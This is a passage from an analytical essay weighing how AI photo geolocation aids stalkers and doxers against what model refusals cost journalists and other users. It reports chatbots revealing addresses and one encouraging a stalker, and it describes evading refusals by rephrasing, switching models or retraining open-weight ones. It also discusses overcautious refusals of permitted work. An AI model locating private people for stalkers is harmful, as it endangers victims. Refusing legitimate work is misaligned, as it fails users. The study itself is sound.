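This number only illustrates the scale. Persistent stalkers probably do both things more often than chance would suggest, and they can try more than one photograph, so the number could be higher. It could also be much lower, because models do worse on pictures of homes, many photographs show places the victim visited only once, and some of these stalkers would have found the victim anyway.

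A third of victims experienced stalking only through technology (calls, messages, monitoring or posts), with nobody following them or turning up. These stalkers may never have wanted to turn up, or they may not have known where to go. No survey has covered this question, but the second explanation is plausible for some, since 45% were strangers or unidentified. Among these victims, 30% feared death or physical harm, compared with 67% of those whose stalkers also pursued them in person. If some stalkers stay online only because they lack an address, making addresses easier to find could lead them to pursue victims in person and put those victims in more danger.

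About 24% of victims said the stalking had lasted two years or more. Saving stalkers that persistent a weekend of searching may change very little. The time saved could matter more in the 18% of cases that ended within a month, if some of those stalkers gave up because continuing was too much trouble.

### Ena Matsuoka and the railway station

The case of the singer Ena Matsuoka shows that a determined person could track someone down before AI with little information from a photo. In 2019 police in Tokyo arrested a 26-year-old man over an assault on her at her home. According to the BBC's *Stalker 'found Japanese singer through reflection in her eyes'* (2019), he told them that he had enlarged a selfie and used Google Street View to identify a railway station reflected in her pupils. He then waited at the station until she appeared, and followed her. He had also studied the curtains and the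 direction of the light in videos she made in her flat to work out which part of the building she lived in.

The reflection therefore led him only to a station. He found her door by waiting and following her, which are among the most common things stalkers do. CDC's *Stalking* reports that 78% of female victims and 76% of male victims had someone follow, watch or spy on them. So accuracy on photographs of homes isn't the only measure of danger. A stalker willing to wait for several evenings only needs a place the victim passes regularly, such as a gym, a café or a bus stop, and models locate such public places much better than they locate porches.

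A chatbot's refusal wouldn't have protected her from this man, because he used a public map and his own eyes. The models that Luo and colleagues tested also did worst on pictures with clues in reflections. They could have saved him work on the easier pictures, and someone less obsessed might have settled for those.

### People who depend on an unknown address

For most people, a stranger's ignorance of their address is a convenience. For a few groups it is the main thing keeping them safe.

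People who have left an abusive partner are probably the largest such group. In the Bureau's survey, 3.8% of separated people were stalked within the year, the highest rate for any marital status and nearly five times the rate for married people. SPARC, an American centre that trains people who work with victims, reports in its *General Stalking Infographic* (2022) that one in seven victims move. The figure appears to come from the Bureau's 2006 survey, which Baum, Catalano and colleagues describe in *Stalking Victimization in the United States* (2009). That survey predates almost all smartphones and used a narrower definition of stalking, based on fear. In the 2019 results, 24% of victims changed their daily activities and 27% changed their personal information, but there is no separate figure for moving home.

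If one in seven stalking victims still moves because of the stalking, nearly half a million Americans do so each year. About 93,000 of them would be victims of former partners if those victims move at the same rate as others, and they probably move more often. They could lose the most from a single photo that reveals where they now live, since their former partners already know almost everything else about them.

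Moving doesn't always hide someone. Courts may require parents to exchange children, and relatives and workplaces stay where they were. Many US states run address confidentiality programmes that keep a participant's new home address out of records such as voter rolls, where companies that sell addresses could otherwise find it. Participants receive a substitute address, usually a post office box, which state agencies must accept in place of the real one, and the programme forwards their mail. Washington State set up the first such programme in 1991.

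These programmes were designed around paper records and don't cover photographs. A participant can follow every rule and still appear in a photograph posted by her daughter's football club that shows the pitch and the hills behind it. Enrolment numbers don't show how well the programmes work, because they count a participant whose abuser never looked for her the same as one the programme protected. Judging the programmes would require knowing how many abusers searched, how many found the participant, and how.

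The surveys are also least likely to reach these people. The Bureau and the CDC both leave out homeless people. The UK's Office for National Statistics surveys people living in households and leaves out those in communal establishments (*Crime in England and Wales*, 2026). A woman in a refuge, or sleeping on a series of friends' sofas, may be missing from all three. The surveys could therefore understate how often a hidden location matters, even if they measure stalking in general quite well.

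**Online creators** are in a different position because they publish pictures for a living and many of their followers know nothing else about them. In March 2025 a man killed a Japanese streamer while she was livestreaming from a Tokyo street. According to Cloudwards' *Viral ChatGPT Photo Geolocation Game Raises Privacy and Safety Concerns*, she owed the suspect money, and he found her by recognising her surroundings. The article doesn't mention AI, and the killing came a month before the AI model release that started the craze for locating photographs.

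He knew her, but he still needed to know where she was at that moment, and he learned that from the broadcast. Waiting to post until after leaving a place protects against this, but it would not have helped Matsuoka, who kept returning to the same station.

In a harassment campaign, many people search for the target at once. In August 2022 the Canadian streamer Clara Sorrenti went to a hotel after somebody sent a false threat in her name and armed police came to her home. She posted a picture of her cat on the hotel bed. Users of the forum Kiwi Farms compared the bedding with pictures of local hotels, identified hers, and had pizzas delivered there to show that they knew where she was. An address broker could not have sold them that location, because she had only just arrived.

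The work of locating a photograph without a model would have put off almost any individual, but a forum can divide it among hundreds of people who enjoy it. Large campaigns could therefore locate photographs before models could. A model may reduce the number of people needed, so that someone with a private grudge and no forum can search as thoroughly.

Activists and exiles have to fear governments, which have more money and patience than the members of any online forum. An exile's home government usually knows his name and face, but his new address is in another country's records, so a photograph may be one of the few cheap ways to find the city he lives in. But a state agency can buy specialised tools or run an open-weight model, so limiting what consumer chatbots will answer protects exiles less than it protects anyone else.

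### What doxers publish

In *Doxing: a conceptual analysis* (2016), the philosopher David Douglas distinguishes doxing that removes someone's anonymity, doxing that makes a person physically easier to find, and doxing that reveals something meant to discredit them. Working out where a photo was taken directly helps a doxer make someone easier to find. It helps remove anonymity only if the place leads to a name, and it hardly helps at all with discrediting someone.

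The most thorough measurement of what doxers publish predates vision-language models. For *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame* (2017), Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues collected more than 1.7 million text files over about 13 weeks from Pastebin, 4chan and 8chan, where people often shared doxes. They trained a classifier to recognise files that exposed someone's personal details, and it found more than 5,000, about 0.3% of the total. Of the several hundred they then read by hand, roughly nine in ten gave a postal address of some kind, and more than half gave a phone number. The targets were more often male than female, and where the doxers stated a motive, it was usually justice or revenge.

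So thousands of doxers obtained addresses without help from a model that could read pictures. This suggests that finding the place was not a serious obstacle to doxing the people in these files. The files don't cover the people who escaped, though, because a doxer who fails to find an address usually has less to publish. To judge whether better geolocation would lead to more successful doxing, we would need to know how many attempts failed and why.

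The files are also a poor record of where the details came from, because doxers tend to list what they have and not how they got it. Many of the files included IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, which point to technical sources such as games and chat servers. Phone numbers and relatives' names could have come from people-search sites, leaked databases, the targets' own accounts or somebody who knew them. A photograph can confirm that an address in such a list is current. This may be the most common use of photographs in doxing, but nobody has measured it.

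National surveys don't supply the missing data. In the Bureau's survey, 23% of stalking victims said the stalker had posted, or threatened to post, inappropriate, unwanted or personal information about them. That category includes rumours and private photographs as well as addresses. The figure also leaves out anyone whose doxer acted only once, because stalking requires repeated acts.

### Cases that involve AI

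At least one AI model has given out a home address in response to a photograph. Futurism reported that in December 2025 Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, posted a picture of his front lawn on X. Another user asked Grok, the site's chatbot, where it was, and Grok replied with an address. Portnoy is famous and his purchase of the house had been in the news, so his name probably helped Grok more than the picture did. A private person's lawn would have been much harder to locate. The exchange still shows how little effort a request takes when the chatbot is built into the site where the picture appears.

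AI has also featured in stalking prosecutions without locating anyone. A Massachusetts man agreed in 2025 to plead guilty to cyberstalking a university professor. Prosecutors said he had set up chatbots to pose as her and invite strangers to her house, and had given the chatbots her address himself. In Pittsburgh, prosecutors charged another man in December 2025 with stalking several women, some of whom he had encountered at gyms. They said he had described ChatGPT as encouraging him. Both men knew where to find their victims, and a rule about locating photographs would not cover the impersonation and encouragement that AI contributed.

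Anthropic has published cases of surveillance, but none of the targeting it describes involves a stalker looking for an individual. *Violence Against Women & Girls and Public Protection Strategic Threat Risk Assessment* (2026), from the British national policing centre NCVPP, lists artificial intelligence among the things creating new risks for women and girls. It covers many kinds of abuse, including fake intimate images, and doesn't single out geolocation.

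The number of known cases would be a poor estimate of how often this happens. Only 29% of the victims in the Bureau's survey had reported the stalking to the police. When a woman's former husband turns up at her door, she usually doesn't know how he found her. He has no reason to explain, and if he is charged with stalking, prosecutors can prove that he came to the house without finding out which program he used to locate the street. If he ran an open-weight model at home, no company may have a record of it.

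Some searches also go unreported because the victim doesn't know about them. For example, a man who has located his former partner's flat and is still deciding what to do doesn't appear in any statistics. The surveys count people who noticed unwanted behaviour, and the Home Office acknowledges that English law makes stalking harder to prosecute when the victim is unaware of it.

The recent rise in stalking in England and Wales also doesn't show what effect these models have had. The estimated number of victims rose from 1.4 million in the year to March 2025 to 1.9 million in the following year, just after o3 made locating photographs popular. Separate ONS figures show that stalking by partners and relatives increased significantly over the same period. But the survey's questionnaire changed at the start of the second year, so there is no clean baseline for comparing stalking before and after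 April 2025. The change probably affected the size of the increase in domestic abuse, and the statisticians think it is too early to call that increase a trend.

Police figures are worse for this purpose. Forces in England and Wales recorded 2,885 stalking offences in the year to March 2015 and 129,076 in the year to March 2024, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Experiences of stalking*. Stalking did not become 45 times as common in nine years, so the rise must partly reflect changes in how police count offences or in victims' willingness to come forward. Such changes can easily hide a change in how stalkers find people.

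### The data that would settle it

Some of the necessary data would be cheap to collect. The UK government told Parliament that it has published police figures on stalking separately from harassment since April 2025 (UK Parliament, *Stalking*, 2026). Those figures count offences, but officers could add one field to the record for whether the suspect knew the victim's address when the stalking began and, if not, how the suspect obtained it.

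Victim surveys could include the same question, and also cover whether the victim moved and whether the stalker found the new home. But even the Bureau's sample is too small to track a rare method. At a rate of 1.3%, its 105,000 respondents included about 1,400 victims. If 28% of those victims had a stalker who was trying to find out where they were, that is about 380 people. If photographs revealed the location in 5% of those cases, the survey would include about 19 of them, and a doubling from one survey to the next might be due to chance.

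Address confidentiality programmes and refuges could provide a better sample, because all their clients need to keep their location secret. Staff could record each time an abuser found a client and go through the likely sources with her, such as a relative, a court document, a tracker in a child's toy, a data broker or a photo. Many of the answers would be guesses, but a sudden increase in cases where a photo was the only plausible source would be hard to dismiss.

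Stalkers' search and chatbot histories would give better evidence of how they find their victims. Police often seize a suspect's phone, and researchers could, with the courts' permission, go through the histories of several hundred convicted stalkers. They could record who tried to locate a photograph, who tried other methods first, and whether the answer was right. They should also record failed attempts, which the doxing files lack. Convicted stalkers are not typical of all stalkers, since most victims never report, and careful stalkers may delete their histories. The study would still show whether a model gave the stalker a location before the first visit or only repeated what the stalker already knew.

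Developers hold the other part of the record, which is their users' stored conversations. Under a court's supervision, they could search those of convicted stalkers and publish how many had asked where a picture was taken and what answers they got. If nearly all of those who asked already had the address, or got it from a relative or a tracker, then locating photographs is a minor part of stalking, and refusals could prevent little of it. If many went to a place for the first time within days of a correct answer, they had been missing the location.

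## Whether refusals prevent misuse, and what they cost other users

Refusing to locate a photo could protect a victim if the stalker lacks only the location, the model could have found it, and the stalker doesn't then find it another way. Companies publish fairly detailed rules on such requests, but little about how often their models refuse or what people do after a refusal.

### Rules, trained refusals, classifiers and bans

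Developers have four main ways to stop people from using a model to find someone. Usage policies set out what customers may not do, and account bans follow once the company notices abuse. Only the other two, training and classifiers, can keep a stalker from getting a first answer. Training teaches the model to decline certain requests, while classifiers are separate programs that screen requests or answers and can block them.

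PC Gamer's *There's no need to overshare on social media* reprints OpenAI's reply to the first reports about o3 in April 2025. OpenAI mentioned trained refusals, monitoring for abuse, and safeguards against "identifying private individuals in images". PC Gamer noted that nobody had yet shown that the models would refuse to locate a picture. A model with a safeguard against identifying people can still work out a woman's street from a photo of her on her balcony, and a stalker who follows her account may already know who she is.

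OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit harassment and attempts to compromise other people's privacy, such as monitoring them or distributing their private information without authorization. They don't mention working out where a photo was taken. A home address is presumably private information, but the town where someone took a holiday picture may not be.

OpenAI also has a Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes as the company's formal framework for how models behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says a model should never give detailed instructions for violating personal privacy. That principle doesn't settle whether a model should name the street in a picture of a porch, because a street name isn't an instruction.

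Anthropic's rules are more specific. Its *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, prohibits locating people "from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, and gives doxing as an example. It also prohibits tracking someone's physical location without consent, even by analysing data collected earlier. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies the same ban to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Journalism is exempt, unless it serves one of the prohibited purposes. The company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes clarify existing rules, and that they draw on surveillance the company observed in the past year.

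The other large developers have had broader rules. Google's generative AI policy, revised in December 2024, prohibited tracking or monitoring people without their consent. xAI's January 2025 policy prohibited violating a person's privacy, and Meta's terms for Llama 4 prohibited inferring private information about people without a legal right to do so. These rules cover stalking, but they did not stop the models from giving addresses. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick gave addresses for more than four-fifths of the pictures in DoxBench, Luo and colleagues' collection of Californian photographs, and xAI's Grok gave one for a photo of Dave Portnoy's lawn.

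Companies ban many accounts, but the totals are of little use for measuring stalking. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans between January and June 2026. That figure includes bans for breaking any of its terms, including the rules on which countries may use Claude, and the company doesn't break it down by reason.

Anthropic's published surveillance cases involve organisations. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that the Chinese government used Claude to analyse social media posts and pick people for what it called "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. In June, Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial surveillance platform. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the company banned the accounts in every case and strengthened its safeguards.

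In these cases, neither the rules nor the models' training prevented the surveillance, and the bans only limited how long it lasted. Bans therefore help much less against a stalker who needs one answer than against an organisation that needs thousands.

### How often models gave an address

Luo and colleagues recorded how often each model in DoxBench gave a street address that they could check. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how often those addresses were close to the true location.

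| Model | Gave an address | Within 564 m, all photographs | Within 564 m, when it gave an address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 7.5% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 19.7% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 13.8% | 17% |
| o3 | 81% | 14.7% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 17.4% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 54% | 12.1% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 5.3% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 4.9% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 6.0% | 47% |

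The Claude rows show the models answering without extended reasoning. Across all settings, the two Claude models gave an address for 9% to 41% of the photographs, depending on whether they reasoned first and whether the researchers asked for one address or three.

Luo and colleagues counted a reply as an answer only if it contained an address in the required format, so a model that refused on privacy grounds got the same score as one that couldn't tell where the picture was taken. Some of the missing answers were probably due to uncertainty rather than refusal. When the researchers asked o4-mini for three possible addresses instead of one, its response rate rose from 54% to 72%. A model that was refusing on privacy grounds should have refused at least as often when asked for three addresses.

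A low response rate can be misleading. GPT-4o gave an address for only 13% of the photographs, but nearly half of those addresses were within 564 metres of the correct location. Its overall success rate of 6.0% therefore matched that of the untrained workers, who attempted almost every picture. When GPT-4o did give an address, it was more reliable than any other model.

The researchers also put the request differently for the pictures that four of the models had left without an address, and the models then supplied one for most of them. About 4% of the Claude models' new addresses were within 564 metres, so most of the answers they had withheld would not have helped a stalker. For GPT-4o, 12% of the previously unanswered pictures now had an address that close. Since it had left 87% of all the photographs unanswered, its silence had hidden roughly

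0.87 × 0.12 ≈ 10%

of the whole collection, more than the 6% it had located. So GPT-4o's reluctance did withhold some accurate locations, but only from people who accepted its first reply.

Postma and Ramalho recorded very few refusals in Bellingcat's October 2026 test of 52 photographs. The fast version of GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, rejected four as unsuitable for geolocation, and Mistral's model rejected one as containing too little information. Kimi K2.6 once failed to give coordinates, and Gemini 4 Argon kept timing out on one photograph. None of these replies mentioned privacy, and Postma and Ramalho list no refusals by models from Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI.

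Bellingcat's results differ from the Claude results in DoxBench, but this doesn't show that Anthropic has relaxed its training. Luo and colleagues asked for the street addresses of pictures that showed people and homes, whereas Bellingcat asked for coordinates and chose pictures that were hard to locate. Still, the leading models of late 2026 do not generally refuse to locate photographs.

### A safety filter and a set of privacy instructions

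Luo and colleagues also tried to make models safer. They first tested Llama Guard 4, Meta's classifier that labels a picture and text together as safe or unsafe. They gave it their photographs with the request for a location, and it labelled every one safe, including those of recognisable people at their homes.

The filter may have failed partly because it checked only the request, which was an ordinary question about where a picture was taken, usually on an ordinary street. A filter that also checks the answer has an easier task, because it can look for a street name and house number. The moderators that Mendes and colleagues tested worked this way and caught most of the replies that revealed too much. But a filter that recognises addresses must still decide which to block, since restaurants have addresses too.

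Luo and colleagues then gave three models a written description of the study's risk levels and told them to refuse pictures that matched it. The table shows the share of pictures for which each model gave an address before and after these instructions.

| Model | Harmless pictures | Person in public (Level 1) | Home (Level 2) | Person at home (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% → 32% | 92% → 8% | 100% → 2% | 88% → 0% |
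| GPT-4.1 | 100% → 98% | 96% → 78% | 98% → 78% | 100% → 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% → 82% | 88% → 62% | 68% → 4% | 70% → 10% |

The instructions made o3 refuse almost everything, including two-thirds of the harmless pictures. GPT-4.1 still answered harmless requests but also gave an address for more than half of the riskiest pictures. Luo and colleagues conclude that such instructions fail to balance safety and usefulness. Gemini did better than that conclusion suggests, at least for homes. It almost stopped giving home addresses while still answering 82% of the harmless requests.

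Even Gemini's result might look poor in everyday use, because few users are stalkers. Suppose that 10,000 people ask about harmless pictures and ten stalkers ask about pictures of homes. With these instructions, Gemini would withhold about six addresses from the stalkers and about 1,600 from the other users, or roughly 250 for each one withheld from a stalker. That may be acceptable if nearly all of the 1,600 were just curious, but less so if they include people checking evidence of a bombing.

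Gemini's result may also be optimistic, because each test was a single question. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, o3 disclosed more when the researchers kept asking. Nobody has published a test of how well DoxBench's instructions work when a user keeps asking.

### Hidden motives and open-weight models

Anthropic's ban on locating people depends on the user's purpose. That is a sensible rule for an investigator reviewing an account, who may be able to find out what the user did with the location. The rule is much harder for a model to apply, because the user can lie about their purpose and the model can't check.

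Some users reveal their motives. Prosecutors say the man charged with stalking in Pittsburgh described ChatGPT as encouraging him, so he had presumably told it something about what he was doing. A model could refuse when a user expresses anger at the person in the picture or keeps asking where the same person is. This would stop some careless users without affecting most journalists. But users who plan ahead may be more dangerous, and they are also more likely to keep their motives to themselves.

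Someone refused by one model can also try another. In DoxBench, a user who got no address from GPT-4o could have tried GPT-4.1, from the same company, which gave one for 83% of the photographs. One company's refusals therefore prevent little misuse while other models, including its own, still answer.

Even if every company with a closed model agreed to refuse these requests, people could still use open-weight models. People who lack the hardware to run one can rent access from a hosting company, and anyone with the right skills can retrain a downloaded model not to refuse. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. In Anthropic's test on Flickr photographs, the open-weight Kimi K3 located 16.7% of the photographs to within a kilometre, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's best model. Anthropic expects open-weight models to catch up eventually.

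How much this weakens refusals depends on how many people switch. Let a be the closed model's success rate, b the open-weight model's, r the share of requests that the closed model refuses, and f the share of refused users who switch. Refusals then lower the overall success rate by

r(a − fb).

If closed models refuse every such request (r = 1) and everyone switches to Kimi, the success rate falls only from 23.7% to 16.7%. It falls to about 8% if half switch, and to about 3% if one in five do. These figures apply to Flickr pictures and assume that people who don't switch give up, though in practice some would try reverse image search.

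Good open-weight models defeat the case for refusal only if most people who want to misuse a model would switch to one. As these models improve, refusals will do less to stop a determined stalker, but they would still stop someone who gives up at the first refusal.

### Whether small obstacles deter people

Defenders of refusals argue that many people give up when a model refuses. They can point to other fields where small obstacles have had measurable effects. In 1998 the UK limited how much of the painkiller paracetamol shops could sell in one packet, although people could still buy more at a second shop. Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated in 2013 that deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales were 43% lower over the following 11 years than expected from earlier trends. Other changes in those years may explain part of the fall, but the result suggests that a modest inconvenience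 can prevent impulsive acts.

An experiment on Twitter is closer to doxing, because it concerned hostility towards other people. Twitter asked some users to reconsider before posting a reply that its software judged offensive. Matthew Katsaros and colleagues reported in 2022 that users cancelled 9% of these replies and revised 22%. Over the whole experiment, users who saw the prompts posted only 6% fewer offensive tweets than those who didn't. A refusal is a bigger obstacle than a prompt, since the user can't click past it.

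Little can be inferred from either case about a person who has pursued someone for two years. Refusals would be more likely to stop people with a passing grudge, and might also make them reconsider by reminding them that their request is wrong.

Obstacles of this kind hardly protect anyone against a large harassment campaign. Suppose that a forum has 200 people looking for someone, and that after a refusal each has only a 2% chance of persisting and finding the place. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

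1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

An obstacle that deters 98 people in 100 can still fail completely, because only one person has to find the location and post it for everyone else. The chance that someone succeeds is probably lower than it would be if attempts were independent, since some photographs are impossible for anyone to locate.

Refusals also affect honest users. Someone captioning a holiday picture cares less about the answer than most stalkers do and will probably give up sooner, but loses little by doing so. The users who lose the most are those who badly need the location and have no good substitute for the model.

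### Who loses when a model refuses

A company may permit journalists to use its model to locate a photograph, but the model may still refuse because it can't tell that they are journalists. Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules, and *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has also taken journalism off its list of high-risk uses, which require review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI was involved. But these rules don't help a reporter if the model's training leads it to refuse to locate a picture of a damaged apartment block because people live there.

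The reporter's options after a refusal depend on training and money. A verification team at a large broadcaster can compare the picture with satellite images by hand, run a reverse image search and pay for a specialised service, so the refusal may delay it by only a few hours. A freelancer with one video and a deadline may have to drop the story. A family looking for a grandmother's house can ask in a public forum if they are willing to show strangers the picture.

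Stalkers have most of these alternatives too, so it is difficult to design a refusal that prevents misuse without burdening honest users. If a refusal barely hinders reporters because Google Lens works nearly as well, the same is true for stalkers. The best counterargument is that stalkers get less use from the alternatives. Unlike investigators, most stalkers haven't learned to locate pictures by hand. They also have to hide their reasons when they ask others for help, while honest people can ask openly. Refusals may therefore hinder an unskilled stalker more than a trained reporter. Among honest users, they are hardest on beginners, who can't locate pictures by hand either.

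People hiding from someone may also need the models to answer. A woman in a refuge might want to check whether a picture reveals which town she is in before she posts it. If the model refuses, she could wrongly conclude that the picture is safe, although the man looking for her may use a model that answers. A refusal with a warning that the picture may reveal her location would be more useful to her, but it would also encourage a stalker to keep trying.

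Investigators who rely on commercial models can lose access for reasons unrelated to privacy. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew several older models when it released GPT-5. It brought back GPT-4o for paying subscribers after users complained, but GIJN reported that the models that had been best at geolocation in Bellingcat's tests remained inaccessible. Google's AI Mode, which came first in the August round of those tests, was available only in India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Refusals would make access less predictable still, because a company can change what its model declines from one version to the next.

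Monitoring can also get honest people banned. An investigator who uploads dozens of pictures from one person's account may look like a stalker to an automated system. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals. Wrongful bans therefore happen in large numbers, but these figures cover bans for every reason, so they don't show how many investigators lost access by mistake. They also leave out people who never appealed.

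### Verified access for journalists and rescuers

Companies could refuse most people and give full answers to users whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic already does this in other fields through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which let people apply to use its models with adjusted safeguards. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to its rules after considering the partner and its commitments, the proposed use and the safeguards.

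These arrangements suggest that government agencies would find it easiest to get access. OpenAI's only example of an approved use is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. Anthropic prohibits using its models to monitor people in police investigations, but reserves the right to adapt its restrictions in contracts with government customers. Agencies also have lawyers to negotiate such terms and staff to document compliance, which a local reporter investigating them would not have.

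Checking individuals instead would help freelancers but would create a different danger. *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (SC Media, 2026) describes a check Anthropic introduced for some flagged accounts. The company may ask for a passport or driver's licence, a selfie and a template of facial geometry, which an outside firm, Persona, processes. Anthropic says the check affects only a small subset of users and lets them appeal instead of losing their accounts. A reporter at a European broadcaster might accept this as an annoyance, but someone who secretly documents abuses by their own government has good reason not to give a foreign company a passport and a face scan along with the pictures under investigation.

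Verification also doesn't show why someone wants a photo located. American police officers have used official databases to look up former partners, and a journalist or rescue worker can be a stalker too. A company would still need to record verified users' searches and have someone review them. Those records would discourage abuse, but anyone who obtained them through a court order or a hack could also use them to identify a reporter's sources.

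Rescue organisations are probably the easiest group to verify, because there are relatively few of them, governments already know most of them, and they can register before a disaster. But volunteers who organise after a disaster, as they did after the Haiti earthquake, can't wait for approval. A registered organisation could let them work under its account if it is willing to take responsibility for them.

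A shared desk might work better for small newsrooms and freelancers. A press association or fact-checking group could hold the verified account and accept pictures from people it doesn't employ, so freelancers wouldn't need a famous employer. Its staff would decide whether to run each search and how precisely to report the location. The desk would be slower than a chatbot, would need funding, and might turn away amateurs.

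Who gets an exception matters more when models refuse to locate more kinds of photos. If they refused only pictures of homes or of recognisable private people, reporters would seldom need an exception, because most war footage shows streets, bases and public buildings.

### Measuring protection and cost

Supporters and opponents of refusals disagree partly about how much privacy is worth, which no experiment can settle. They also disagree about how well refusals prevent misuse and how much they hinder other users, both of which can be measured.

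A developer could start by distinguishing pictures its model refuses to locate from pictures it can't locate. It can do this by running the model without the restrictions, which outsiders usually can't do with a closed model. Using pictures of homes whose occupants have agreed to take part, it would count as protected only those that the unrestricted model places within 564 metres and the public version declines to locate. The developer should publish this number alongside the share of harmless pictures that the public version declines to locate, and repeat both counts with users who rephrase their requests or give false reasons.

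An experiment could then show how many people give up when a model refuses. Researchers would ask participants to work out where photos of consenting volunteers' homes were taken, and would randomly assign each participant a model that answers or one that refuses. Everyone could also use any other tool for an hour. If 17% succeed with the model that answers, the researchers would need about 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a success rate half as high in the other group.

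Participants would have no grudge against the volunteers, so their persistence would be a poor guide to a stalker's. The researchers could pay separate groups different amounts for a correct answer to see how motivation changes the result. If refusals stopped poorly paid participants but not well-paid ones, this would support the claim that refusals deter casual misuse but not determined stalking.

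Newsrooms, human-rights groups and rescue organisations could measure how much refusals hinder their work by logging them for several months, recording what each picture showed, whether they found the location anyway, and how much time they lost. Freelancers and volunteers would have to take part too, since large organisations' logs would leave out the people with the fewest alternatives. AI companies could also report how many accounts they banned for trying to locate someone, and how many of those bans they reversed.

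A live experiment on ordinary users would be more realistic than one with paid participants. But the company would have to answer a random selection of requests that it would otherwise refuse, and a few of those might come from real stalkers.

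## Protection that does not depend on the model refusing

People can often get around a refusal by rephrasing the request or switching to another model, so anyone who doesn't want to be located may need protection that works even when the model answers. People can be selective about which pictures they post, or alter them first. Platforms can warn users or alter pictures before publishing them. The law can punish people who search for a victim, or hold companies responsible for helping them.

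### What posters can do, and what stays exposed

Removing metadata is still worth doing, but the models in tests by Anthropic and by Grainge and colleagues located photographs without it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *GeoCloak* that major platforms and operating systems have begun to strip location data by default, so many people already have this protection and are still exposed.

PetaPixel advises people who worry about privacy not to share photos of their current location. Posting later hides where someone is now, but not where they live or regularly go. Limiting who can see a photo keeps it from strangers unless a follower passes it on. This limit works less well against a former partner, who may share friends with the victim.

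Cropping can remove a revealing detail, but the rest of the scene may still be enough to locate the photo. *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs* (Ma, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues, 2025) cites an older experiment in which ordinary filters and cropping stopped a system from locating up to 19% of the photos it could otherwise have located. Today's models are better at locating photos than that system was.

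In DoxBench, Luo and colleagues blurred the revealing details in pictures by hand, which made the pictures harder for three models to locate. The share placed within 564 metres fell from 47% to 7% for o3, from 15% to zero for GPT-4.1, and from 50% to 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used only about 20 pictures, so the exact figures are unreliable. The median errors after blurring were between 1.6 and 5.7 km, which often still puts the guess in the right part of a city.

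It is also hard to know what to blur. When Luo and colleagues covered the key clue in a photograph from Cleveland, o3 still found the correct spot using the waterfront and railway tracks. When they did the same to a photograph from Suzhou, China, o3 could identify only the city. Shi and colleagues used a program to find and remove the revealing details in their 525 ordinary photographs, but the share that GPT-5 mini placed within a kilometre of the true location fell only from 17.0% to 10.9%.

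Adding random noise, like the grain in a photo taken in the dark, was less dependable. Luo and colleagues tried ten strengths on 50 pictures from each of their risk levels. At a moderate strength, o3's errors grew for pictures of homes but hardly changed for pictures of people in public. In one case the noise made o3 misread two street names, which made its guess less accurate. With more noise it could not read the names, so it relied on other details and regained some accuracy. It recognised one distinctive landscape even at the highest strength, which badly degrades a picture.

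Learning about the risk may make people more careful. Ma and colleagues gave 19 people, aged 19 to 37, an app that showed them what a widely available AI model could work out from their photos and let them blur or crop the revealing parts. After two weeks, participants said they were more aware of the risk and intended to change how they took and shared pictures. The study had no comparison group, and it measured intentions more than lasting habits. Ma and colleagues also cite research on "privacy fatigue", in which people know the risks but are too worn out by privacy settings to act.

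### Photographs that the person can't change

All these measures work only before a photo goes online, and a photo that was hard to locate in 2020 may be easy to locate now.

Other people's posts are a bigger problem, because people may not know they appear in them. Someone who tags a friend at a restaurant reveals where both of them were. Ma and colleagues mention that some users delete their accounts to protect themselves, but their contacts can keep sharing information about them.

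Platforms can do more than individuals to keep photos from revealing locations. A platform could warn a user that a picture probably reveals where a friend lives, or replace its stored copy of an old picture with an altered one if the owner agrees. Shi and colleagues suggest that even a simple tool that only flags risky pictures would be useful. Such warnings would help people who have never heard of geolocation, but warning users about every holiday photo would soon add to their privacy fatigue.

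### How a small change can mislead a model

Researchers have also developed ways to alter a photograph so that people see the same scene but a model gets the location wrong. The usual method is an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern calculated to disrupt a model. A digital picture is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, and the perturbation δ changes each of them slightly:

x′ = x + δ, where no |δᵢ| is larger than ε.

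In *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) limit the change to any brightness value in an image (ε) to 16/255 of the full range, or 16 steps.

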